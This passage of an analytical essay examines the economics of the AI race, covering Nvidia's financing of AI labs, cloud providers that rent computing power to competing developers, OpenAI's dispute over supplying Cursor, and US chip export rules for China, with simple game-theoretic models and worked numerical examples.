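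The Ohio guarantee helps only OpenAI. A promise of unlimited support for one side could end a war of attrition at once, but a rival would have little reason to give up because of this guarantee. It has a ceiling, doesn't cover OpenAI's other costs, and won't begin until 2028 at the earliest.

Nvidia's shares in laboratories, however, weaken its incentive to delay. In the introduction's example, a party with an end payoff of 60 preferred delay because its payoff was below the threshold of 100. If that party buys 5 per cent of every laboratory and the winner will be worth 1,000, its end payoff rises by 50 to 110, and it now wants the race to end sooner. For Nvidia this effect is probably small so far, since all its shares in other companies are worth about five months of its net income at the October rate. The effect would grow if the winner became far more valuable than any laboratory is today.

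### Demand after the race

Perhaps the best argument against suspecting Nvidia is that it may sell more chips once the race is over. Suppose it would earn f′ a year for ever afterwards. Its end payoff is then f′/r, and the condition for preferring delay, f > rW, becomes

f > f′.

Nvidia gains from a longer race only if it would make more profit while the race continues than after it ends. Because its sales are growing so quickly, the comparison has to use the same year for both cases, such as its profit in 2030 if the race is still going and if it has ended.

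Developers use chips both to train models and to run them, and people will go on using AI after somebody has won the race. Nvidia says the price of tokens, the small units of text in which developers sell AI output, has fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May, while use has accelerated. The investor Beth Kindig takes this as a sign that cheaper AI will raise total demand for chips. Nvidia's sales for national AI projects more than tripled in a year, and those for "physical AI", such as robots, nearly tripled, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*.

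If laboratories accounted for a quarter of Nvidia's sales and halved their purchases after the race, its other sales would have to grow by a sixth to make up the difference. At the growth rates Nvidia forecasts, that would take a few months.

But some of those other sales also depend on the race. Cloud companies buy chips partly to rent them to laboratories, and governments buy them partly because they fear falling behind. Nvidia expects its five largest American hyperscale customers to invest $1.3 trillion in AI next year, according to Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*. They might invest less without the race. Goldberg adds that Nvidia "does not have a lock" on the market for chips that run models, where dozens of products compete. Nvidia's profit could therefore shrink after the race even if demand for chips grew.

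Whether a long race suits Nvidia also depends on how the race would otherwise end. One winner with a popular product would need many chips, though it might design them itself. A negotiated stop that limited training but let companies sell existing models would hurt Nvidia less than one that limited computing power. A financial collapse would hurt it in any case. Nobody outside the company can say with confidence whether f is larger than f′, and Nvidia's management may not know either. A long race is most likely to suit Nvidia if the alternative is a single winner with its own chips, and least likely if the alternative is an economy in which many companies need to run AI.

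### Selling more or keeping rivals level

Nvidia's record also fits poorly with a policy of helping laggards. Its largest guarantee supports OpenAI, one of the front-runners. In November 2025 NVIDIA (2025) announced plans to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI and an initial 1 gigawatt for Anthropic, which would be using them at scale for the first time. A supplier that wanted to even out the race would be unlikely to start by planning ten times as much capacity for the company that was already its larger customer. The two figures aren't entirely comparable, because OpenAI's was a minimum and Anthropic's a first instalment, and Anthropic also rents chips from Google.

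A company that simply wants to sell as much as possible would do most of what Nvidia does. It would supply every laboratory, lend to customers who were short of money, take shares in promising ones and speak warmly of a market with many buyers. The two motives lead to different decisions mainly when helping a laggard costs something:

| Situation | Selling as much as possible | Keeping rivals level |
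|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories offer the same price for scarce chips | The earlier or more reliable order goes first | The laggard's order goes first |
| The leader offers more for chips that a laggard wants | Nvidia accepts | Nvidia sometimes refuses |
| One laboratory pulls ahead | Financing follows its growing orders | Financing shifts to its rivals |
| A laggard can't repay its debts | Nvidia lends only if it expects to profit | Nvidia lends at an expected loss |
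| Other lenders become willing to finance customers | Nvidia lends less | Nvidia keeps financing laggards that other lenders reject |

Outsiders would need delivery dates, prices and loan terms for individual customers to check most of these, but there is a little evidence on the last of these possibilities. Kress said that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating" future investments and guarantees as other sources of capital became available, and its commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion to $32 billion in a quarter. Both suggest that Nvidia was filling a gap left by banks and investors. One quarter is too short to be sure, and the company had just changed its leader.

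### The market fall of autumn 2026

A supplier that lends to its customers can also lose money if they fail. In October 2026 an index of American-listed chip companies fell for eight trading days in a row, its longest losing streak since 2008, according to The Straits Times' *‘All of this is going to pass’*. Investors doubted that AI spending could continue while borrowing was becoming more expensive. CoreWeave, a neocloud whose biggest backers include Nvidia, lost a quarter of its market value in a week, and its bonds fell to prices that usually signal distress.

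Nvidia's shares lost about a quarter of their value in the month before its November results, according to the German investor article *Nvidia Aktie*. Huang's troubles caused some of that loss, since the shares fell as much as 19 per cent in the days around his resignation. The results beat analysts' forecasts, but on Friday 20 November the shares fell more than 14 per cent, their worst day in about 22 months. Investors worried about slower growth, lower margins and spending by the largest cloud companies.

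Neocloud shares had risen sharply after Kress's remarks three days earlier. CoreWeave gained 9 per cent in overnight trading, and two others, Nebius and IREN, gained more than 10 per cent, while large chip companies such as Intel and AMD gained between 2.7 and 4.7 per cent. Good results from Nvidia would have lifted all of them, but the larger gains for neoclouds suggest that investors think these companies depend on Nvidia's support as well as on demand for AI.

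Suppose a customer brings its supplier a profit of 15 a year. If the customer fails, an ordinary supplier loses that profit. A supplier that also holds shares in the customer worth 10, has guaranteed 15 of its debt and is owed 4 for earlier sales could lose another 29 at once. Kress argues that the risk is limited because Nvidia can sell the chips to someone else if a partner changes its plans. This argument works if one customer fails during a shortage, but not if many cut their orders at the same time.

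The Ohio guarantee couldn't have cost Nvidia anything this autumn, because none of it had taken effect. Even the full $118 billion of guarantees is less than three times Nvidia's free cash flow of $43.8 billion in the latest quarter. The supply commitments are a bigger danger because they are more than three times as large as the guarantees, and over half fall due in the year to January 2028, whether or not customers are still buying.

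This exposure gives Nvidia a different reason to keep weak customers going. In the introduction's second table, a party that expects an end payoff of 20 from a financial collapse has a position worth 66.7, and halving the yearly chance of a collapse adds 2.0. If guarantees turn that payoff into a loss of 20, the position is worth 63.3, and halving the chance of a collapse adds 3.6. The guarantees therefore almost double the party's gain from making a collapse less likely, which it might do by lending more to a customer that would otherwise fail. Such a rescue could prolong the race even if the lender only wanted to protect its earlier loans.

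## Cloud companies that rent to their own competitors

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all rent computing power to AI developers whose products compete with theirs, and all three own shares in some of those developers. When a developer fails, Nvidia loses a customer. Google also loses a customer if the developer rented Google's chips, but it may gain the developer's users because it sells its own Gemini models.

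In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic described Google, Amazon and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. It must pay them the minimum amounts in the table whether or not it uses the capacity. The shareholdings are those planned for after the listing, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reported on 17 November.

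| Cloud company | Stake in Anthropic | Value at the planned share price | Anthropic's minimum purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | $135–150 billion | $110 billion up to 2036 |
| Google | 13.7% | $125–140 billion | $114.5 billion up to 2033 |
| Microsoft | Investment of up to $5 billion | – | $44.9 billion |

Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic by October and promised up to $15 billion more if the company met certain conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A sponsor trying to keep a lagging developer in the race would instead pay more when sales were poor.

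OpenAI has similar ties. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it held about 27 per cent of OpenAI and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In November OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. Amazon then pledged up to $50 billion to OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, which has probably reduced Microsoft's percentage stake.

The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models to their customers and keep a fee. These sales made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic warns investors that the three companies can see its prices and could favour their own models.

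Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design chips. The investor's newsletter article *Nvidia and the Hyperscalers High Stakes Poker Game* (UncoverAlpha, 2026) estimates that Google produces more than three million chips a year and that Amazon's chip revenue is over $25 billion a year. Microsoft is well behind and wants Anthropic as the main customer for its next chip. Anthropic's orders help these companies build an alternative to Nvidia, so it is worth more to them than the rent it pays.

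### When worse service for rivals pays

A cloud company that rents to a competitor can harm it without refusing to supply it. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a provider that runs AI models, sells outside developers access to them and competes with those developers through its own application. A cloud company faces the same trade-off between supplying and competing when it rents chips to a rival laboratory.

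The provider first sets a price for access and chooses the quality of service that its own application and each rival will get. It can make a rival's service slower or less reliable, limit how much text the model accepts, or withhold features. The rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter. Each active firm then invests in its application and sets a price, and consumers choose among the applications.

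Let S be the market share of the provider's application, m its profit per sale, and s the share of each rival. A fraction α of an application's quality depends on the provider's service. Each rival pays p for access, is active with probability ρ and receives service of quality q. If q rises by 1 per cent, ρ rises by η per cent. The provider serves its own application better than its rivals' when

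αmS[(1 − S) + s] > pρη/q.

The left side is what the provider's application gains when it gets slightly better service and a rival gets slightly worse service. The right side is the income from access that the provider loses because worse service drives rivals away.

Besanson applies the model to real companies and estimates a quality gap of 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, on a scale from 0 to 1. His formula doesn't produce these figures from the values he lists. With his values for Google (α = 0.8 and m = 0.4), Google's own application could never get a service quality above 0.08, while its rivals would get about 0.19. OpenAI's values lead to the same contradiction. His ranking of the companies therefore deserves little weight, although the condition does follow from his assumptions.

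Here is a case built from that condition with invented numbers. The provider's application has half the market and two rivals have a fifth each. Let α = 0.8, p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5. In Besanson's model of demand, an application with half the market earns a profit of 2 per sale. If the cost of quality q is q²/2, the provider gives its own application service of 0.40. It improves a rival's service until the extra income from access no longer covers the cost and its own lost sales:

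q = pρη/q − αmSs.

A provider without an application of its own would have no sales to lose, so the last term would disappear.

| How strongly rivals react to quality (η) | Rivals' service if the provider had no application | Rivals' service when it has one | Gap from its own application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2.25 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0 |

These figures are calculated with market shares fixed, though worse service would shift them. They show that rivals get better treatment if they can easily leave, and that unequal service is a poor measure of foreclosure. In the first row the gap in service is 0.24, but rivals would get only 0.07 more from a provider that didn't compete with them. In the last row everyone gets the same service, yet rivals still get 0.07 less than they would from that kind of provider.

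Besanson proposes that regulators look for foreclosure by sending identical requests through a provider's own application and through the access it sells to others. This audit would detect the gap in the first row of the table but nothing in the last. Even a gap that widens over time can have innocent causes. Developers complained in early 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model had got worse, and some suspected that the company had moved computing power to newer projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that a shortage of capacity would look much the same from outside.

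He also considers customers who are tied to one provider. A provider may treat everyone well at first, wait until rivals have built their products around its service, and then let quality fall until they are barely willing to stay. Anthropic has signed contracts that run for up to a decade, but it rents from several suppliers and uses several kinds of chip, so it is harder to lock in than a developer with one supplier. That protection is weaker in a shortage, because the other suppliers may have no capacity to spare.

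A provider can also keep its best model from competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the cyber-capable Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners. By Besanson's measure, this gave Anthropic a commercial advantage over the customers it left out. Besanson still treats the restriction as a legitimate safety measure, because the partners included Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic had published its reasons and promised a wider release once it had safeguards.

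### A paying rival or a victory

Suppose a cloud company makes a profit of 12 a year from renting chips to a laboratory. If it shut the laboratory out and all the laboratory's customers switched to its own model, it would gain 40 a year. Some customers may choose another developer instead, so shutting the laboratory out is profitable only if more than 30 per cent of them switch to the cloud company's model. If the company also holds shares in the laboratory that earn it 3 a year and would become worthless, the threshold rises to 37.5 per cent. In a chip shortage, however, it could rent the same chips to someone else straight away, so it would lose only the 3 and the threshold would fall to 7.5 per cent.

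Owning shares in a tenant is a real deterrent at today's prices. If Anthropic's value fell by a tenth, Google would lose about $13 billion. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google are about $16 billion a year if spread evenly over seven years, and only part of that is profit.

The calculation changes if the company expects somebody to win the race. Suppose it earns 20 a year, 12 from the tenant and 8 from its own models. The company, the tenant and an outside developer each win at a rate of 0.1 a year. Winning is worth 300 to the company. A win by the tenant is worth 180 to it, because it holds shares in the tenant, and a win by the outsider is worth 60. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the company's expected income and winnings are worth 185 today. The company would like the race to last, because earning 20 a year for ever is worth 200 and the average ending is worth only 180, but it will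 still try to win because its own victory is worth 300.

Shutting out the tenant costs the company 12 a year and removes a competitor. If the company inherits all of the tenant's chances of winning, its position is worth 185, the same as before. If half of those chances go to the outsider, its position is worth 155. The company therefore prefers to keep renting to the tenant. If victory were worth 400, it would shut the tenant out as long as it inherited more than 71 per cent of the tenant's chances.

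A cloud company that also develops its own AI models is most dangerous to a developer renting from it when its models are the closest substitute for the developer's and winning the race is worth far more to it than the rent. A cloud company with weak models has little to gain from harming the developer, because the developer's customers and chances of winning would mostly go to other companies.

SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026 and develops the Grok models, rents computing power to rival AI developers. Anthropic reportedly pays it $1.25 billion a month and Google $920 million, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* (2026). The startup Reflection agreed to pay another $150 million a month from July, which brings the total to about $28 billion a year. Musk had said that SpaceX would keep its Colossus 2 data centre entirely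 for Grok and its other AI tools, but Reflection's chips are there. Either SpaceX or Reflection can end their contract with 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

Google and Amazon have less reason to want a long race than their rental income suggests. Even if the race ends in 2028, Anthropic owes them minimum payments until 2033 and 2036, provided it can still pay. Google and Amazon are also less exposed to a sudden end than Nvidia, which has ordered parts years ahead. UncoverAlpha notes that cloud companies commit early to land and buildings but buy chips only months before a data centre opens. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company could slow its spending on chips, the largest data-centre cost, if demand changed.

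### What regulators found

In a January 2025 report, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received shares, rights to some of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, a say in the developers' decisions. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, make it costly for the partners to change cloud companies, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology and business. The staff did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law.

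European regulators mostly asked whether the partnerships amounted to mergers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it couldn't investigate them under merger law, and closed its cases on Amazon and Anthropic in September 2024, Google and Anthropic that November, and Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025. It found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but didn't control it. The European Commission had reached a similar view of Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024.

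The US Justice Department at first wanted a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, as part of its case over Google's dominance of search. It dropped this demand in March 2025 and asked instead for advance notice of future investments. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its ties to the cloud companies had attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

Merger law is a poor fit for the problem in Besanson's model because a supplier can give a customer worse service without controlling it. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, which makes a merger case harder to bring, but a supplier without votes can still delay chip deliveries. None of these decisions establishes whether the cloud companies treated Anthropic or OpenAI worse than their own teams. The Commission's staff came closest, but they described such treatment only as a risk.

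### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI also supplies competitors, though it is not a cloud company. In August 2026 it announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI that had offered OpenAI's models to its users for nearly four years. SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in a deal that closed on 14 August. SpaceX wanted a strong coding tool to compete with products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Fortune (2026).

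Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract on 12 November and would not provide any new models before then. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI added that it needed to be sure customers would use Astra, its forthcoming model, as agreed.

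OpenAI also had a commercial motive. The research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal strengthened Codex and turned access to models into a competitive weapon. But it was an incomplete way to shut out a rival. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, and developers could still have used its models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. Cursor also offered other companies' models, so many of its users might have stayed and switched models. OpenAI would then have lost Cursor's payments without gaining those users for Codex.

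The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said the agreement put stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs, but these protections remain vague. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the companies didn't disclose the financial terms.

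OpenAI probably wouldn't have agreed to supply its most capable model if it had mainly wanted to weaken a competitor. The new safeguards fit the reason it gave in August, and would matter most if OpenAI feared that SpaceX would train its own models on the outputs. But the same events are also consistent with OpenAI using the threat of a cutoff to get better terms. According to Clubic, the technology site TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its own stock market listing, and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI, as it does to Anthropic. Neither company has confirmed these guesses.

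## Selling AI chips to both the United States and China

OpenAI could decide by itself whether to keep supplying Cursor, but Nvidia needs permission from two governments to sell its more powerful chips in China. Washington licenses the exports and Beijing controls the imports, and since 2022 they have seldom both been willing to allow the sales.

### From the first controls to the H200

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia then expected its sales to China and other affected countries to fall significantly and was working on new chips that would stay within the limits.

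In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for one of these chips, the H20, and in August President Trump said that Nvidia would pay 15 per cent of its Chinese H20 revenue in return for licences. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025 because large orders never came, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. The government's share of that would have been about $7.5 million. Huang estimated at the time that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year.

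On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The official rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials, who had previously presumed they would refuse a licence for such chips, would now judge each application on its merits.

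The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity needed to fill them. China may receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The rule covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that officials still by default refuse shipments to China from anywhere else. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must enter the United States before they can go to China, and the US government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff.

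### What reached China

Getting Washington's permission to sell the H200 to China proved easier than getting the chips into the country. Days after Trump's announcement in December 2025, David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). On 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

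Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 each, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Another 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports.

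Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2 per cent of its revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers the whole Hopper family of chips, not only the H200. The tariff would have raised $600 million if it had applied to the full price of every chip.

The $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Even if all that revenue came from those chips, it would amount to only $4,000 each, and an H200 costs several times that. Nvidia must have recorded most of those sales in another quarter or not at all, unless Reuters' chip count is much too high.

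On 17 November Kress said, without giving a reason, that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* called this a notable shift for a company that had fought for years to sell more there. The refusals in Beijing are enough to explain the decision, although Huang, the loudest advocate of the exports, had also resigned the week before.

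### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting computing time from data centres in other countries. The October 2023 rule stopped Nvidia from exporting chips to a third country for a Chinese company, but it didn't address such rentals. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

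A new American rule meant to close this route took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at about 750 H200s. The chips waiting in Hong Kong would be enough to bring 800 data centres to the limit. Shipments to Brazil and the four Asian countries also need licences, unless the customer is an American company. Data centres that already rent more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

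The rented chips probably matter far more to Nvidia than the licensed sales. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Licensed sales, at $2.4 billion a quarter, come to less than $10 billion a year. Kress replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. Both could be right as long as chips are scarce, because Nvidia could replace the lost sales by selling to those customers.

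Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The talks have produced no known change in what Nvidia may sell.

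### Nvidia's case for selling

Huang argued that keeping American chip makers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Kessler defended the January rule in similar terms, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch. If developers in China never learn to use those chips, a Chinese supplier gets the revenue and experience of serving them, and may later compete with Nvidia abroad.

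The best evidence for Huang's argument is what happened to the H20 and the H200. Nvidia regained permission to sell after years of restrictions, but by then Chinese suppliers had become strong enough for Beijing to turn most of Nvidia's chips away. According to James, Chinese-made chips dominate the Chinese market.

But the same events show the limits of his argument. Beijing restricted the H200 even though American licences were available, because it wanted to depend less on American technology. More generous licences wouldn't have made Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia if their own government was determined to prevent it. Beijing might have been less determined without the 2022 controls, but nobody can test that now.

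Supporters of sales can also argue that trade keeps the two governments talking about safety, though the talks evidently don't require large chip sales. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. Few H200s had arrived in China by then. The agreement on military AI came in the same week as the new restrictions. A complete ban on sales might still end the talks.

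### The lead in computing power

Opponents of these sales say that every chip sold to China narrows the American lead. Chinese companies rented American chips in other countries, which suggests that they couldn't get enough computing power at home. This supports the opponents' claim that the chips are valuable to China, but also Huang's claim that Chinese developers would use American technology if they could.

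In 2025 Epoch AI counted the world's large AI computing clusters and found about 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The count missed many clusters and is now more than a year old. It also classified clusters by location, so a cluster in Malaysia that served a Chinese company didn't count as Chinese.

Licensed sales can't have changed the ratio much. China accounted for about one dollar in every 45 of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026. The large unknowns are how many chips Chinese factories make and how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad. China's best models are four to eight months behind the American ones, a smaller gap than a ratio of five to one might suggest.

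To see how much larger sales would matter, suppose the United States has 75 units of computing power, China has 15, and a supplier has five more to sell. As before, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. The table shows how much each country's chance would rise if it got all five units.

| Strength depends on | China's chance at the start | Added to China's chance if China gets them | Added to the American chance if the United States gets them |
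|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of computing power | 31% | 3.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Computing power itself | 17% | 4.4 points | 0.9 points |
| The square of computing power | 4% | 2.8 points | 0.4 points |

Selling five units of chips to China would shift the odds of winning the race about five times as much as selling them to the United States, because they would increase China's total by a third but the US total by only a fifteenth. This holds whether returns are increasing or decreasing. If both countries valued victory equally, China would pay more for the next chip, and the US government would have good reason to object to the sale.

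### What the arms dealer's conditions imply

In Vesperoni's model, the dealer sells to both sides if arms are cheap enough and the buyers compete for a fixed prize. Military advantage is close to a fixed prize, since whatever one country gains the other loses, but much commercial use of AI is not. For example, a Chinese shopping site with better recommendations takes nothing from the United States, and the November rule exempts commercial recommender systems.

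The dealer in that model can sell without permission, but the outcome changes if one buyer's government can forbid a sale to the other. In the earlier example, each buyer paid 0.25 for two units of arms that cost the dealer 0.125 to make. If the buyers are the United States and China and both buy, the United States keeps 0.25 after paying the dealer. If Washington blocks the sale to China, the United States keeps 0.5.

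The ban is worth 0.25 to the United States and reduces the dealer's profit by 0.125. If the United States allowed the sale to China and charged a 25 per cent fee, it would collect only 0.0625. Even if it took the dealer's whole profit, it would recover only half of what it lost by allowing the sale. So if the chips really do shift the balance between the two countries, the $600 million that the tariff might have raised is a poor reason to sell them.

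A ban is worth less to the United States if Chinese companies can make the chips themselves. It would be worth only 0.1 if it led China to make one unit for itself, and nothing if China made both. Nvidia and its opponents disagree mainly about how soon Chinese factories could replace the banned chips.

The example also suggests why Beijing might refuse Nvidia's chips. If an arms dealer charges a buyer everything the arms are worth, the buyer loses nothing by refusing them. Nvidia charges less than its chips are worth, but Beijing may still refuse them if it expects imports to hold back China's own chip industry.

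Nvidia's lobbying shows that it wanted Chinese customers, but not that it wanted the race between the two countries to be close or to last. A closer race could benefit the company indirectly by raising its sales elsewhere, where an increase of about 2 per cent would be worth as much as all its licensed sales to China last quarter. But Nvidia had an obvious reason to want access to a market that Huang valued at $50 billion a year, whatever the effect on the race.

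TSMC's interests differ slightly from Nvidia's. It earns money from every H200, whichever country buys it, and leaves Nvidia to argue over who can buy them. It would hardly mind if Chinese designers displaced Nvidia, provided that it manufactured their chips. American rules make this difficult, because they presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. The November rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If China replaces American chips with its own, Chinese factories will probably make them rather than TSMC.

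### What the governments want

A government's export policy should depend on what it wants from the race:

| Aim | Export policy that fits | Closest American measure |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting lead | Sell older chips late and in limited numbers | The January rule on the H200 |
| A quick win | Sell no advanced chips and stop rentals too | The November rule on rented access |
| Parity, as the basis for a treaty | Sell until China has nearly caught up | None |

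The first two aims conflict if a ban helps Chinese chip makers. Suppose a ban immediately takes five units of computing power from China, but Chinese factories then add one extra unit a year. China is worse off for five years and better off after that. A government should impose the ban if it expects the race to end in two years, but hesitate if it expects the race to last ten. Someone who thinks the race has no finish line, as Furman does, has the most reason to worry about the later years.

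American policy contains both aims. The January rule was meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That is a modest goal, since it would still be met if China fully caught up. Ten months later the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the stricter rule, which it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

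The two rules probably reflect a disagreement inside the administration more than a change of plan. Bessent had complained of delays at the Commerce Department, the bureau's parent, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump had put off tougher limits and said he didn't want to "insult China" before his visit. He also suggested that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Such a delay would suit a government seeking a lasting lead, but Trump only raised the idea in an interview, and it isn't policy.

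Beijing seems to want access to American chips without depending on them. It limits imports of the H200 but objects to American limits on exports, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule. China can also withhold supplies of its own. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Each government gains some bargaining power from what the other still needs to buy. This is a political flow payoff, and it lasts only until the other side can supply itself.

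### When a gap allows a deal

Chip sales affect the gap in AI between the United States and China. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine what size of gap lets rivals avoid racing. In their model, two states accumulate AI knowledge one discovery at a time, and the first to cross an unknown threshold develops transformative AI, which ends the competition. In each period, a state decides whether to do research. Research is expensive, sometimes produces a discovery, and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states.

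The leader and the laggard can make a deal in which the laggard stops doing research and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either breaks the deal, they race from then on. The deal guarantees the leader's victory, gives the laggard technology that the leader has already tested, and reduces accidents for both.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each discovery the leader shares lowers its payoff by 0.45 in every later period, because it no longer has that technology to itself. Winning the race instead of losing it is worth 5 a period. If the leader is one discovery ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. With a lead of two, both keep the deal. With a lead of three or more, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears the laggard enough. Stafford and Trager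 call this the Goldilocks effect, since the deal holds only when the gap is neither too small nor too large.

Surprisingly, the leader is more willing to share when losing the race would hurt it more. In this example, if the harm from losing falls from 4 per period to 1, the leader won't share at any gap. A large gap prevents a race when ordinary AI discoveries have little value, because a laggard that is far enough behind will give up or accept a deal, but no gap is large enough to prevent one when those discoveries are very valuable.

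Paying the laggard to stay out is less reliable than sharing technology. The laggard would fall further behind each year, until the leader could stop paying without any risk of a race. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money and race while it still can. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, so the leader continues to have a reason to honour the deal.

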